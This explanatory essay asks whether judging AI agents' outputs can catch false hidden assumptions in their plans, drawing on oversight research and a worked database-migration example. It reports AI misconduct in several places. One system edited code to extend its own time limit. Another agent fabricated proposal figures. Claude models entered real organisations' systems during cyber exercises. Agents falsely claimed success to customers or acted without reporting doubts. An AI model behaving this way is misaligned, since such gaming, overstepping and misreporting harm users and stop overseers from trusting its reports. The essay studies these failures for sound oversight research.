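# Can Oversight of Outputs Catch Hidden Assumptions in AI Agents' Plans?

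## How AI agents plan, and how their work is checked

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. While a chatbot answers a request with text, an agent can also search the web, open files, run a program, change a database or send an email, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool) that agents made through the company's public programming interface.

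An agent consists of a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, and the ordinary software around it, which runs the tools, stores information and passes results back to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this software the harness and uses "agent" only for the model and the way developers prompt it. For oversight, it is more useful to count the harness as part of the agent, because an error can arise in either the model or the harness.

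### From a goal to a report

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to write to every customer whose order is late and refund the delivery charge. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request, and other agents use the same basic loop. The harness combines the manager's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt. The model processes the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without requesting another tool.

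An agent's plan is the sequence of steps it intends to take, whether or not it writes them down. In the shop, the plan might be to find the late orders, draft a message, send it and issue the refunds. The agent's first action is a database query, which returns 340 orders, 20 of them without an email address. The agent then adds a step to its plan, to list those 20 customers for the staff to telephone. After several more actions, it reports that it has written to 320 customers, refunded 340 delivery charges and attached the list.

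Codex has a tool that only updates the task plan, which gives the user something to read while the agent works. But the loop doesn't depend on a written plan, and an agent can change course between two actions without announcing it. Bolin points out that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. In the shop's case, it is the 320 emails that customers have already received.

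The trace is the record of the agent's actions, tool results and comments during a task. Even a detailed trace can be incomplete. In the Codex example, the commands and their results appear in plain text, but the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is also encrypted, and the agent then works from this condensed account of its earlier steps.

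### The goal-plan-execution gap

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. Errors can create this gap at two points. When the agent turns a goal into a plan, it can misread what the user wants or fill in something the user never specified. When it turns the plan into actions, it can lose track of earlier information, mishandle an unusual case or misuse a tool. Passi and Singh expect better agents to make these errors less often but not to eliminate them. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent when nearly everything goes right.

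The gap exists because users delegate not only labour but also what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A language model identified the decisions and attributed them to the person or the agent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference is large, so a user who controls the plan may still leave most of the choices about how to carry it out to the agent.

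The shop manager's request contains a choice of this kind. A late order could be past the date promised to the customer or past the warehouse's internal target, and she didn't say which she meant. A good agent might ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that about 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. The company warns against reading too much into this, because the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. An agent that doesn't ask has to assume one meaning and carry on.

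An agent can also make an error between an appropriate goal and an acceptable result, as happened in a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork. Researchers there were testing agents on routine analyses, including a comparison of how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. One agent instead used a single fly as a proxy for the whole group, which ignored the variation between individual flies. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's mean, so the figures fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the run passed. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had got from the goal to the result.

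The same laboratory had to watch for a smaller mistake that an agent can make when moving data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the items in a list from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that doesn't correct for the difference can shift every label on a video by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the resulting graph can look plausible, but each label may now describe the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

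Agents can also get around a limit they should have worked within. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. During testing, when experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

### Five points at which oversight can act

People can intervene at five points: when rewarding a model during training, approving a plan, approving single actions, reading the trace, and judging the finished work. What they can see varies a good deal between these points.

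Developers train the model long before the shop manager types her request. They shape its behaviour partly through rewards, which are numerical scores that training pushes the model to increase. For some tasks, an automatic test can supply the score, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. For many others, such as writing a tactful apology to a customer, no such test exists, so developers use human feedback.

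They begin by having the model produce two or more outputs for the same task and asking people which they prefer. They then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a model trained on judgements of quality, whose scores they will use to train the first one. It assigns each output a number, and its training raises the numbers of preferred outputs relative to the ones people rejected. In a common version of the method, the predicted probability that a person will prefer output A to output B is

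$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance of being the favourite. Finally, the developers have the original model attempt many more tasks, score the attempts with the reward model and adjust the original so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward model saves labour: people can compare a limited number of outputs, and training needs scores for far more than that.

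The people who make the comparisons see only the outputs that developers show them. If these are finished answers, they don't see which files the agent opened, what it skipped or what it assumed. The reward model learns from their verdicts, so it starts with the same limited view. Training that rewards the final result is called outcome-based supervision. The main alternative, process-based supervision, rewards each step that the supervisor judges to be sound. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, report that signals about the outcome alone become less informative as tasks grow longer. One reason is that a single failing score after 200 actions doesn't identify which action caused the failure.

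Plan approval happens after the user sets a goal and before the agent acts. The shop manager would see the four steps and could object before anything goes out to customers. She would not see the tool results that will later lead the agent to revise those steps. She also would not see choices the written plan leaves out, such as which date the agent will use for the step "Find the late orders."

A person can also approve actions one at a time. They see each command before it runs, but often lack the context to tell how it fits into the whole task.

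The trace gives the widest view of an agent's work. A reader of the shop agent's trace could find the database query, see which date it used and check the number of orders it returned, but traces can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a small geographical puzzle about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log came to 7,230 words. Even with such a log, users often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its strategy halfway through. Passi and Singh consider asking the model for an explanation afterwards a poor substitute, because these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

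The most familiar check is to judge the finished work. The manager reads the report, opens a few of the emails and adds up the refunds. She can then tell whether the messages are polite and the arithmetic is right, but not whether those 340 customers were the right ones, unless she goes back to the database and works that out herself. Passi and Singh observe that both research on human oversight and many of the agent systems they examined lean towards checks made after the work is over. Checking the accuracy of the output is among the simplest of these.

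An output is whatever a reviewer is given to judge, such as an answer, a finished piece of work or a proposed plan. Output-based oversight means checking or training an agent by judging its outputs without testing the assumptions behind them. It includes the manager's review of the finished emails, her approval of a written plan and the comparisons of outputs used to train a reward model.

### How long agents work unattended

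For most requests, the agent works only briefly before returning to the user. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined tasks. Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of independence, since a faster model does the same work in fewer minutes. Counting actions avoids that problem. In Anthropic's later analysis, each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

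Some companies describe much longer runs. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising group, says its coding agents worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. He is describing his own company's software, and his account includes no measurement to show that there were no mistakes. According to ter Haar, staff write the requirements before a run begins, and on projects lasting several days the agents test their code against those requirements and review one another's work.

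An agent that works alone, whether for an hour or two days, bases its plan on assumptions about the user, the world and its own earlier work. Many of these assumptions never appear in what a reviewer sees, or can't be checked one at a time. Can oversight of outputs, through human reviewers or training on their feedback, catch the errors these assumptions cause when they are false?

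## What a hidden assumption in a plan is

Suppose a small company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent writes a four-step plan: export the data, load it onto the new server, run the company's tests on the copy, and delete the original. The export finishes without an error and all 112 tests pass. The agent deletes the old server and reports that the move is complete.

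The database had 40 tables (a table holds records of one kind, such as customers or orders), but the export contained only 38. The agent had logged in with an account that had no access to the other two, so the database left them out of every list it returned, and the export tool skipped them. The tests passed because the company's programmers had written them for its website, which reads neither table. One of the missing tables held the payment history of closed accounts. The other held the names of customers who had opted out of marketing emails, and a week later the marketing department emailed them along with everyone else.

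The plan could work only if the export contained every table. That condition appears in neither the plan nor the report, and it was false.

### Conditions a plan depends on

An assumption of a plan is a condition C such that the plan reaches its goal if C holds and fails if C doesn't, given that everything else goes as it should. In symbols, let S be all the states the world might be in, and let W be the states in which carrying out the plan reaches the goal. Each assumption is then the set of states in which it is true, and the plan works only where all of them are true at once:

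$$W = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

One false assumption is enough to ruin the plan. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) uses similar notation for an agent's evidence. Let σ be the set of states that could have produced everything the agent has observed. The evidence shows C to be true if every state in σ is also in C, and false if none is. Otherwise it leaves C open. In the migration, the agent would have seen the same thing whether the database had 38 tables or 40, so when it deleted the original, its evidence left open whether the export was complete.

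The definition doesn't require the agent to have thought of C, just as a person who sits down relies on the chair without thinking about it. Whether a plan assumes C depends on the plan's details. If the agent had kept the old server for a month, someone could have fetched the two missing tables, and an incomplete export would not have made the plan fail.

Preferences and default choices can look like assumptions. A preference is part of the goal. The company may want its new server in Frankfurt rather than Dublin, and that wish is neither true nor false. But the agent's guess about what the company wants is an assumption, because it can be wrong. A default choice settles something that doesn't affect success, such as the order in which the agent copies the tables. A default can still depend on an assumption. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer,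 a user asked an agent to share some notes with someone the user knew only slightly. The agent left the sharing option at its default, "Full Access". That was harmless only if the user was content to give that person full access.

A reasoning mistake is an error in getting from premises to a conclusion. If the agent adds up the table sizes incorrectly, anyone who repeats the sum will find the mistake without learning anything new about the server. Rechecking the reasoning this way won't reveal a false assumption, because the reasoning built on it may be correct.

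A lie is a statement that the speaker has reason to think false. The agent in the migration did not lie, since it had no evidence of the missing tables. *Just Do It!?* also describes an agent that had to ensure a proposal's acceptance. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. The paper classifies this as an assumption made when instructions are ambiguous. The agent may have assumed that the user wanted acceptance by any means, but the 95% is a fabrication whether or not that assumption was correct.

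### Why nobody can list them all

The migration also needs the network to stay up, the new disk to be sound, both servers to store dates in the same way, and nobody to add a customer during the copying. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. He had met it while trying to express common sense in formal logic. A rowboat will take you across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

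McCarthy illustrates the point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

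No statement of the puzzle could exclude every such objection, so McCarthy proposed a general rule: an action works unless something prevents it. His version for moving toy blocks is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall s\;\big[\,\forall z\,\neg\,\text{prevents}(z, \text{move}(x,y), s)\;\rightarrow\;\text{on}(x, y, \text{result}(\text{move}(x,y), s))\,\big]$$

This means that if no thing z prevents moving block x onto block y in situation s, then x is on y after the move. The reasoner then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing it knows implies a problem with the boat, such as a missing oar, it concludes that the boat is usable. McCarthy called this step circumscription. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion already proved, but a conclusion reached by circumscription can be overturned by one, such as the fact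 that the boat leaks.

McCarthy thought that successful people and programs have to jump to conclusions in this way. He also thought that, except in puzzles, they should treat those conclusions as hypotheses, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan. Today's agents don't use his logic, but they face the same problem as anything else that plans with limited information. A reviewer therefore can't reasonably demand a complete list of an agent's assumptions, and a gap in the list isn't a sign that the agent is hiding something.

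### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

If nobody can list every assumption, planners need a way to choose which ones to examine. The research institute RAND developed a method for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption broadly, as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The method keeps only the important assumptions, those whose negation would significantly change the plans. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it fail.

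In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is close to the definition of an assumption given above. The most dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Nearly every plan relies on the sun rising tomorrow, but that assumption is not vulnerable, so nobody needs to monitor it. A plan to eat dinner on a restaurant's patio relies on dry weather, which is much less certain.

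Dewar has planners prepare three things for such assumptions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the table. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if the host's own is unreliable. In the migration, the signpost would be a difference between the number of tables an administrator sees on the old server and the number on the new one. Exporting from the administrator's account would be a shaping action, and keeping the old server for a month a hedging action.

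When the RAND team applied the method to a draft of Army doctrine, they identified 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. In the sample they published, they judged only the implicit assumptions to be arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective, and the draft contained no discussion of what to do if they weren't. This is one case, judged by the people who invented the method, and Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a planning tool has prevented. Still, the case gives some reason to expect that the assumptions most likely to hurt planners are ones they haven't written down.

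The RAND team could study a finished document and interview the officers who wrote it, whereas an agent may form and revise its plan within minutes. But many of an agent's assumptions are already true or false when it acts, so someone could check them, just as someone could have counted the tables. The Army's assumptions were about the future, which nobody could inspect.

### Two ways of being hidden

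An assumption is visible if the reviewer can find it in the material in front of them or infer it from that material. It is separable if the reviewer can test it without judging the whole plan. A hidden assumption lacks visibility, separability, or both, and the migration has an example of each case.

| | Separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | The written plan includes the claim that the new server has enough disk space. One command settles it. | The written plan includes the claim that the new system will cope with the busiest shopping day of the year. Testing this means running the whole migrated system under that load. |
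| **Not visible** | The export contains every table. Nobody has written this down, but an administrator can test it by comparing two lists. | No forgotten program still depends on the old server. Nobody has written this down, and the company keeps no list of its programs. The only sure test is to switch the server off, which is what the plan does. |

Whether a reviewer can see an assumption depends on what they receive and what they already know. An administrator who read the agent's trace might notice which account it had used and guess the rest, but the company's owner probably would not. Even a clearly written step can leave out its assumption. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of how people review plans written by AI, includes a plan for analysing customer reviews. One step identifies the issues customers mention most often.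 The researchers wrote out an assumption behind this step, that customers mention a thing more often the more it matters to them. A reader could approve the step without considering that assumption.

Separability can change as the plan goes on. Comparing the tables is easy until the agent deletes the old server, and impossible afterwards. Several steps can also depend on one premise. Here the loading, the testing and the deletion all depend on the export, so a reviewer who judges each step alone may approve all three without checking the premise.

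### Intent, the world, surroundings and earlier work

Agents make assumptions about what the user wants because people leave a lot out of their requests. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine a single sequence of actions. Sometimes the ambiguity is in a single verb. In the migration, "move" might mean the company wanted the old copy gone, or only that it wanted the new one in use. The test cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026) include a request to "finalize" something, which can mean saving it or sending it, and a request to "clear" notifications, which can mean archiving them or deleting them.

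In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions to research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected conversations from three junior researchers over two weeks and found 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

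The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three standard tests and gave both versions to three research agents. A language model judged how well each answer met the need in the full question, and it scored answers lower when the agents had not been given the details. The citations in those answers still supported the claims about as well as they did with the full questions. The agents often carried on without asking, even when they recognised that something was missing, and their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. Three junior researchers are a small sample of users, but the pattern fits *ACCORD* (2026), which describes agents relying on expectations from training when they could have looked for the answer in their environment.

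Assumptions about the state of the world can be wrong even when the user's intent is clear. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request depends on there being only one reservation under that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned when there were actually two. Across this and similar tasks, 36 agents cancelled or took the equivalent action in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations. When it listed one but gave a total of two, they acted in 54% of runs, even though the total proved the assumption false. Three of the newest models never acted in either case, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search returned one reservation and no sign of another.

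An agent may also accept a false report from the user. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's vague description of a faulty device when they could run a diagnostic tool. It also describes agents that abandon part of a task because they wrongly believe they lack a tool for it.

An agent may be wrong about its surroundings, for example by treating real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where this harmed outsiders. Anthropic had given its Claude models exercises that required breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding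 between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the environments. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, a model gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. For most of each run, the models treated what they found as part of the exercise.

The three models dealt with contrary evidence in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this didn't lead it to stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the system date, which was in 2026, as proof of staging, and it never reconsidered. An internal research model assumed for most of its run that everything was simulated, then found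 that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. The details come from the company itself, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) relies on the same disclosure. But the disclosure is unusually specific about the premise involved, and the behaviour of Mythos 5 is a useful warning that once an agent accepts a premise about its surroundings, it can interpret evidence against that premise as further support for it.

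Finally, an agent relies on earlier work, its own or someone else's. The migration depended on tests that the company's programmers had written for another purpose, and on the agent's record that the export had succeeded. If the harness condenses that record to a note such as "database exported", the note no longer shows which account the agent used. Dewar describes something similar in organisations, which carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work, until these are simply how things are done. New assumptions also arise during the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports user studies of a web agent, found that many arise at decision points that nobody can predict during planning.

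### Who knows about the assumption

Dewar and colleagues divide explicit assumptions into those that planners choose and those that a superior directs them to make, and implicit assumptions into those that are unrecognised and those that are suppressed. With an AI agent's plan, one has to ask whether the agent recognises an assumption and whether the reviewer does, since either may know of one that the other has missed.

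Both may know of an assumption and still be wrong about it. The lack of internet access in Anthropic's exercises was a directed assumption, because the company wrote it into the models' prompt. It was also separable, and Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem. The premise wasn't hidden by the definition above, but nobody tested it because everybody took it to be true. Making an assumption visible and separable allows a reviewer to catch it but doesn't ensure that the reviewer will.

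Sometimes an agent has information that the user lacks. Most of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report that two reservations matched when asked separately, and many mentioned the total in their reasoning. Most still acted in at least a quarter of the runs where the search gave that total. In a further test with 13 agents, the researchers made the action reversible, so that an agent could cancel first and then tell the user about the doubt. Twelve acted despite the total, and 11 of those told the user in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. These results don't show that the agents deliberately hid the doubt, but the effect on the user is similar, because the user can't object to something they never hear about.

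Conversely, the administrator in the migration might know that ordinary accounts can't see two of the tables. She can use that knowledge only if she finds out which account the agent used.

Sometimes neither of them knows. In five of the cases in *AgentAbstain*, including those with "finalize" and "clear", no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. *AgentAbstain* calls it "safety-by-luck" when a model doesn't recognise an ambiguity but happens to choose the less risky reading. A good result in such a case is no evidence that the agent would choose well next time.

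Making an agent more cautious doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question, because its behaviour can depend only on what it has read. The migration agent was in this position, provided that nothing else it could read pointed to the missing tables. Its account listed 38 tables, and would have done so whether or not two more existed. A more cautious agent would have stopped just as often when the export was complete as when it wasn't. To tell the two cases apart, the migration agent needed an account with access to every table, or an answer from someone who knew how many there were.

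## Why judging the output can miss a false assumption

An agent that reads exactly the same thing in two situations can't tell them apart, and neither can a reviewer who sees only its output. If the report on the database migration looks the same whether or not the export was complete, a reviewer who has only the report can't judge the two cases differently.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

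1. A reviewer's verdict depends only on what they see and what they already know.
2. The same output can reach the same reviewer both when an assumption is true and when it is false.
3. The plan succeeds if the assumption is true and fails if it is false.
4. So any fixed verdict on that output is wrong in one of the two cases.

In symbols, let w₁ be a state of the world in which the assumption C is true, and w₀ a state in which it is false. Write o(w) for the output the reviewer receives in state w, k(w) for what they know beforehand, and f for the rule that turns the two into a verdict. Premise 2 makes o and k the same in both states, so by premise 1

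$$f(o(w_1), k(w_1)) = f(o(w_0), k(w_0))$$

By premise 3, the right verdict is "accept" in w₁ and "reject" in w₀, so a single verdict must be wrong in at least one of them. This is true for any rule f, including the one a perfect reasoner would use, so a cleverer reviewer would have the same problem.

A reviewer can still choose between missing failures and rejecting good migrations. Suppose 1,000 companies order the migration, the export is incomplete in 50 cases, and all 1,000 receive the same report. A reviewer who accepts every report is right 95% of the time but catches no failures. One who rejects every report catches all 50 failures but also rejects 950 good migrations. Rejecting a tenth of the reports at random catches about five failures, rejects about 95 good migrations, and is right 86% of the time.

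Accuracy is a poor measure here, because the reviewer who catches nothing scores best. Statisticians often use Youden's J instead:

$$J = P(\text{reject} \mid C \text{ false}) + P(\text{accept} \mid C \text{ true}) - 1$$

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. All three reviewers above have a J of 0 because each rejects good and bad migrations at the same rate.

Knowing the 5% failure rate helps the reviewer decide whether to accept such reports at all. If a failed migration costs the company L and rejecting a good one costs it B, accepting a report costs 0.05L on average and rejecting it costs 0.95B. Accepting is cheaper when L is less than 19 times B. A company facing a large fine for lost records might therefore reject every such report until someone has checked the export.

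The problem can arise even when the outputs differ. Suppose 10 of the 50 incomplete exports produce a report with a warning, and complete exports never do. A reviewer who rejects every report with a warning catches those 10, which gives a J of 0.2, but misses the other 40 failures among the 990 reports without a warning. In general, a reviewer with no other information can't achieve a J higher than the total variation distance between the outputs when C is false and when C is true. This distance is the largest difference, over all possible sets of outputs, between the probability that an output falls in the set when C is false and the probability that it does when C is true.

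### What the reviewer already knows

One objection is that reviewers have knowledge of their own. Suppose the report gives the number of exported tables as 38, but the administrator remembers that the database had 40. She is right to reject the migration. In the notation above, k differs between the two states, because if the database had held only 38 tables, she would have remembered 38. Premise 2 is therefore false for her, and the argument doesn't apply.

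This objection succeeds here, but only because the output contains something she can compare with what she knows. If the report said only "export complete", she would have no number to check. The company's owner, who has never looked inside the database, couldn't check the number even if the report included it.

An administrator who has seen restricted accounts cause incomplete exports has good reason to worry, and might raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%. That may persuade her to check this particular export, but her general experience can't show whether it is complete, because she would have the same experience either way.

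### Waiting for the result

Premise 2 concerns the information the reviewer has at the time of the verdict, so discovering a plan's failure later, as happened with the migration when the marketing emails went out, doesn't contradict it. A complaint a week later is new information. Waiting for such information helps if the failure becomes apparent while someone can still repair the damage.

In the migration, that moment passed when the agent deleted the old server, a week before the first sign of trouble. Keeping the server for a month would have saved the opt-out list, but the company still couldn't have unsent the emails. The other missing table, the payment history of closed accounts, might not matter to anyone until a tax audit three years later, when even a backup kept for a month would be gone. So one false assumption can cause several kinds of damage, each with its own deadline for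 repair, and a reviewer who waits for results may meet some deadlines and miss others.

Delay also makes the cause harder to find. By the time of the audit, other people will have built reports and programs on the new database, and someone will have to work out which of many changes lost the records. If nobody traces the loss to the migration, the reviewer won't learn that she should have rejected it.

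Premise 3 is a simplification too, because many failures are partial. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of office agents in a simulated workplace, 1,351 of the 2,483 failed tasks still earned some credit. A wrong acceptance matters less when the failure is small or easy to undo. L is then lower, so accepting becomes more reasonable, even though the reviewer still can't tell the two cases apart.

### Running a test

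A reviewer who doubts the report can run a test. This is usually the best response, but it goes beyond output-based oversight because it adds a new observation. The test helps only if its result would be different when the assumption is false. The migration's 112 tests would have passed whether or not the assumption was true, but a comparison of the two table lists would have failed immediately.

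Tests can also miss a false assumption when the agent writes them itself. If the agent misunderstands a request, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, so the wrong code passes.

### When agents report failed work as done

Premise 2 requires only that true and false assumptions can lead to the same output. Agents' final reports offer some evidence of how often the two lead to similar outputs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents on long projects, labelled 2,157 of these reports. Agents gave a clean report, one that called the step complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement, after 52% of failed steps and 73% of steps that passed. Clean reports were therefore only about 1.4 times as common after success as after failure. At these rates, a clean report in the migration example would lower the chance of failure from 5% to about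 3.6%.

Sometimes an agent does the work correctly but is wrong about where it should go. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." The user wanted to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. But that pull request tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the agent's push didn't update it. A reader of the report would see, accurately, that the tests and the push had succeeded.

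In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents told simulated customers with what the company's database contained afterwards. The data came from 9,876 published runs of eight models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended with a false claim of success, such as a refund the agent had never issued. In 44%, the agent admitted it had failed or handed the customer over, and the rest were unclear. The 616 runs with false claims were about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, roughly 7% of such claims were false, close to the 5% in the migration example.

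False reports are common in some settings, but no single rate applies to agents in general. In Advani's study, false claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things. Advani treats this check as a hypothesis for the lower rate, because only one setting had it. In 5.3% of the 4,943 tasks in *AutoBuddy*, agents claimed to have done the work without making any change that the graders could score. These cases were about a tenth of all failures. Agents stopped to ask or reported a problem more than three times as often.

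Advani then tested whether language models could tell the false successes from the real ones. Five models read the runs and rated how likely each was to have failed. The best model rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

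But a much simpler program, which counted words and pairs of words, scored 83% on tasks it hadn't seen before. Advani had identified the false successes partly by their closing phrases, which might have made them easy for such a program to recognise, but hiding 30 of the telltale words from it barely changed its score. So the outputs differed in a way that the language models could have used but missed, and for many of these runs premise 2 is false in the strict sense.

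The program had learned that difference from runs already labelled as successes or failures. The labels depended on a check of the database, so the program had information that a reviewer reading a single report lacks. What it learned was also fairly specific to the kind of task it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 67%. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of the original runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the runs it flagged were not false successes. That makes it useful for deciding which runs a person should check.

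### Twenty requests in a row

A false report does more damage when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured this with the benchmark BOBA-Bench. It divides the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each for a change that the project's developers once made. Language models wrote the requests from the tests that the developers added at the time. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code left from its earlier requests, and submits when it judges the work finished. The benchmark then runs the tests for every request so far. The agent never sees the tests or their results, and the next request follows whether or not they pass.

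The ten agents used the same harness with different models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39%). On average, only 39% of chains got through all 20 requests without a failure.

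The fall from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that mistakes cause further mistakes. An agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each request would complete 20 requests without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Cuadron and Gupta find that a nearly constant failure rate accounts for the 39% figure. Their experiments that changed the code underneath a request provide better evidence.

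In the first comparison, agents did almost as well building on their own code as on human developers' code when all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests. The average difference was one percentage point, so agents' correct code is a sound basis for more work.

Then they let agents carry on after a request they had wrongly submitted as complete. The next request failed 18 points more often than after a verified success, even though the count left out failures it had merely inherited. Part of this gap arises because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To allow for that, the researchers gave three of the agents the same requests on top of the developers' correct code:

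| Agent | Failure rate on the developers' code | Failure rate after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 25% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two agents are too large for that. An unnoticed mistake seems to make the next request harder, though how much harder varies between agents.

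Most mistakes also stayed in the code. Of the 12,401 hidden tests that failed at some point, only 27% passed again later, usually within one or two requests. This is a reason to doubt that a mistake's effects will eventually bring it to light. The agents kept working on the same code and could have found the failures, but nothing directed their attention to the fault.

### Why the agents didn't notice

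The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run were only slightly less likely to fail the hidden tests (8.3%, compared with 8.6% for all submissions). More than half of the mistakes (59%) came after a passing run.

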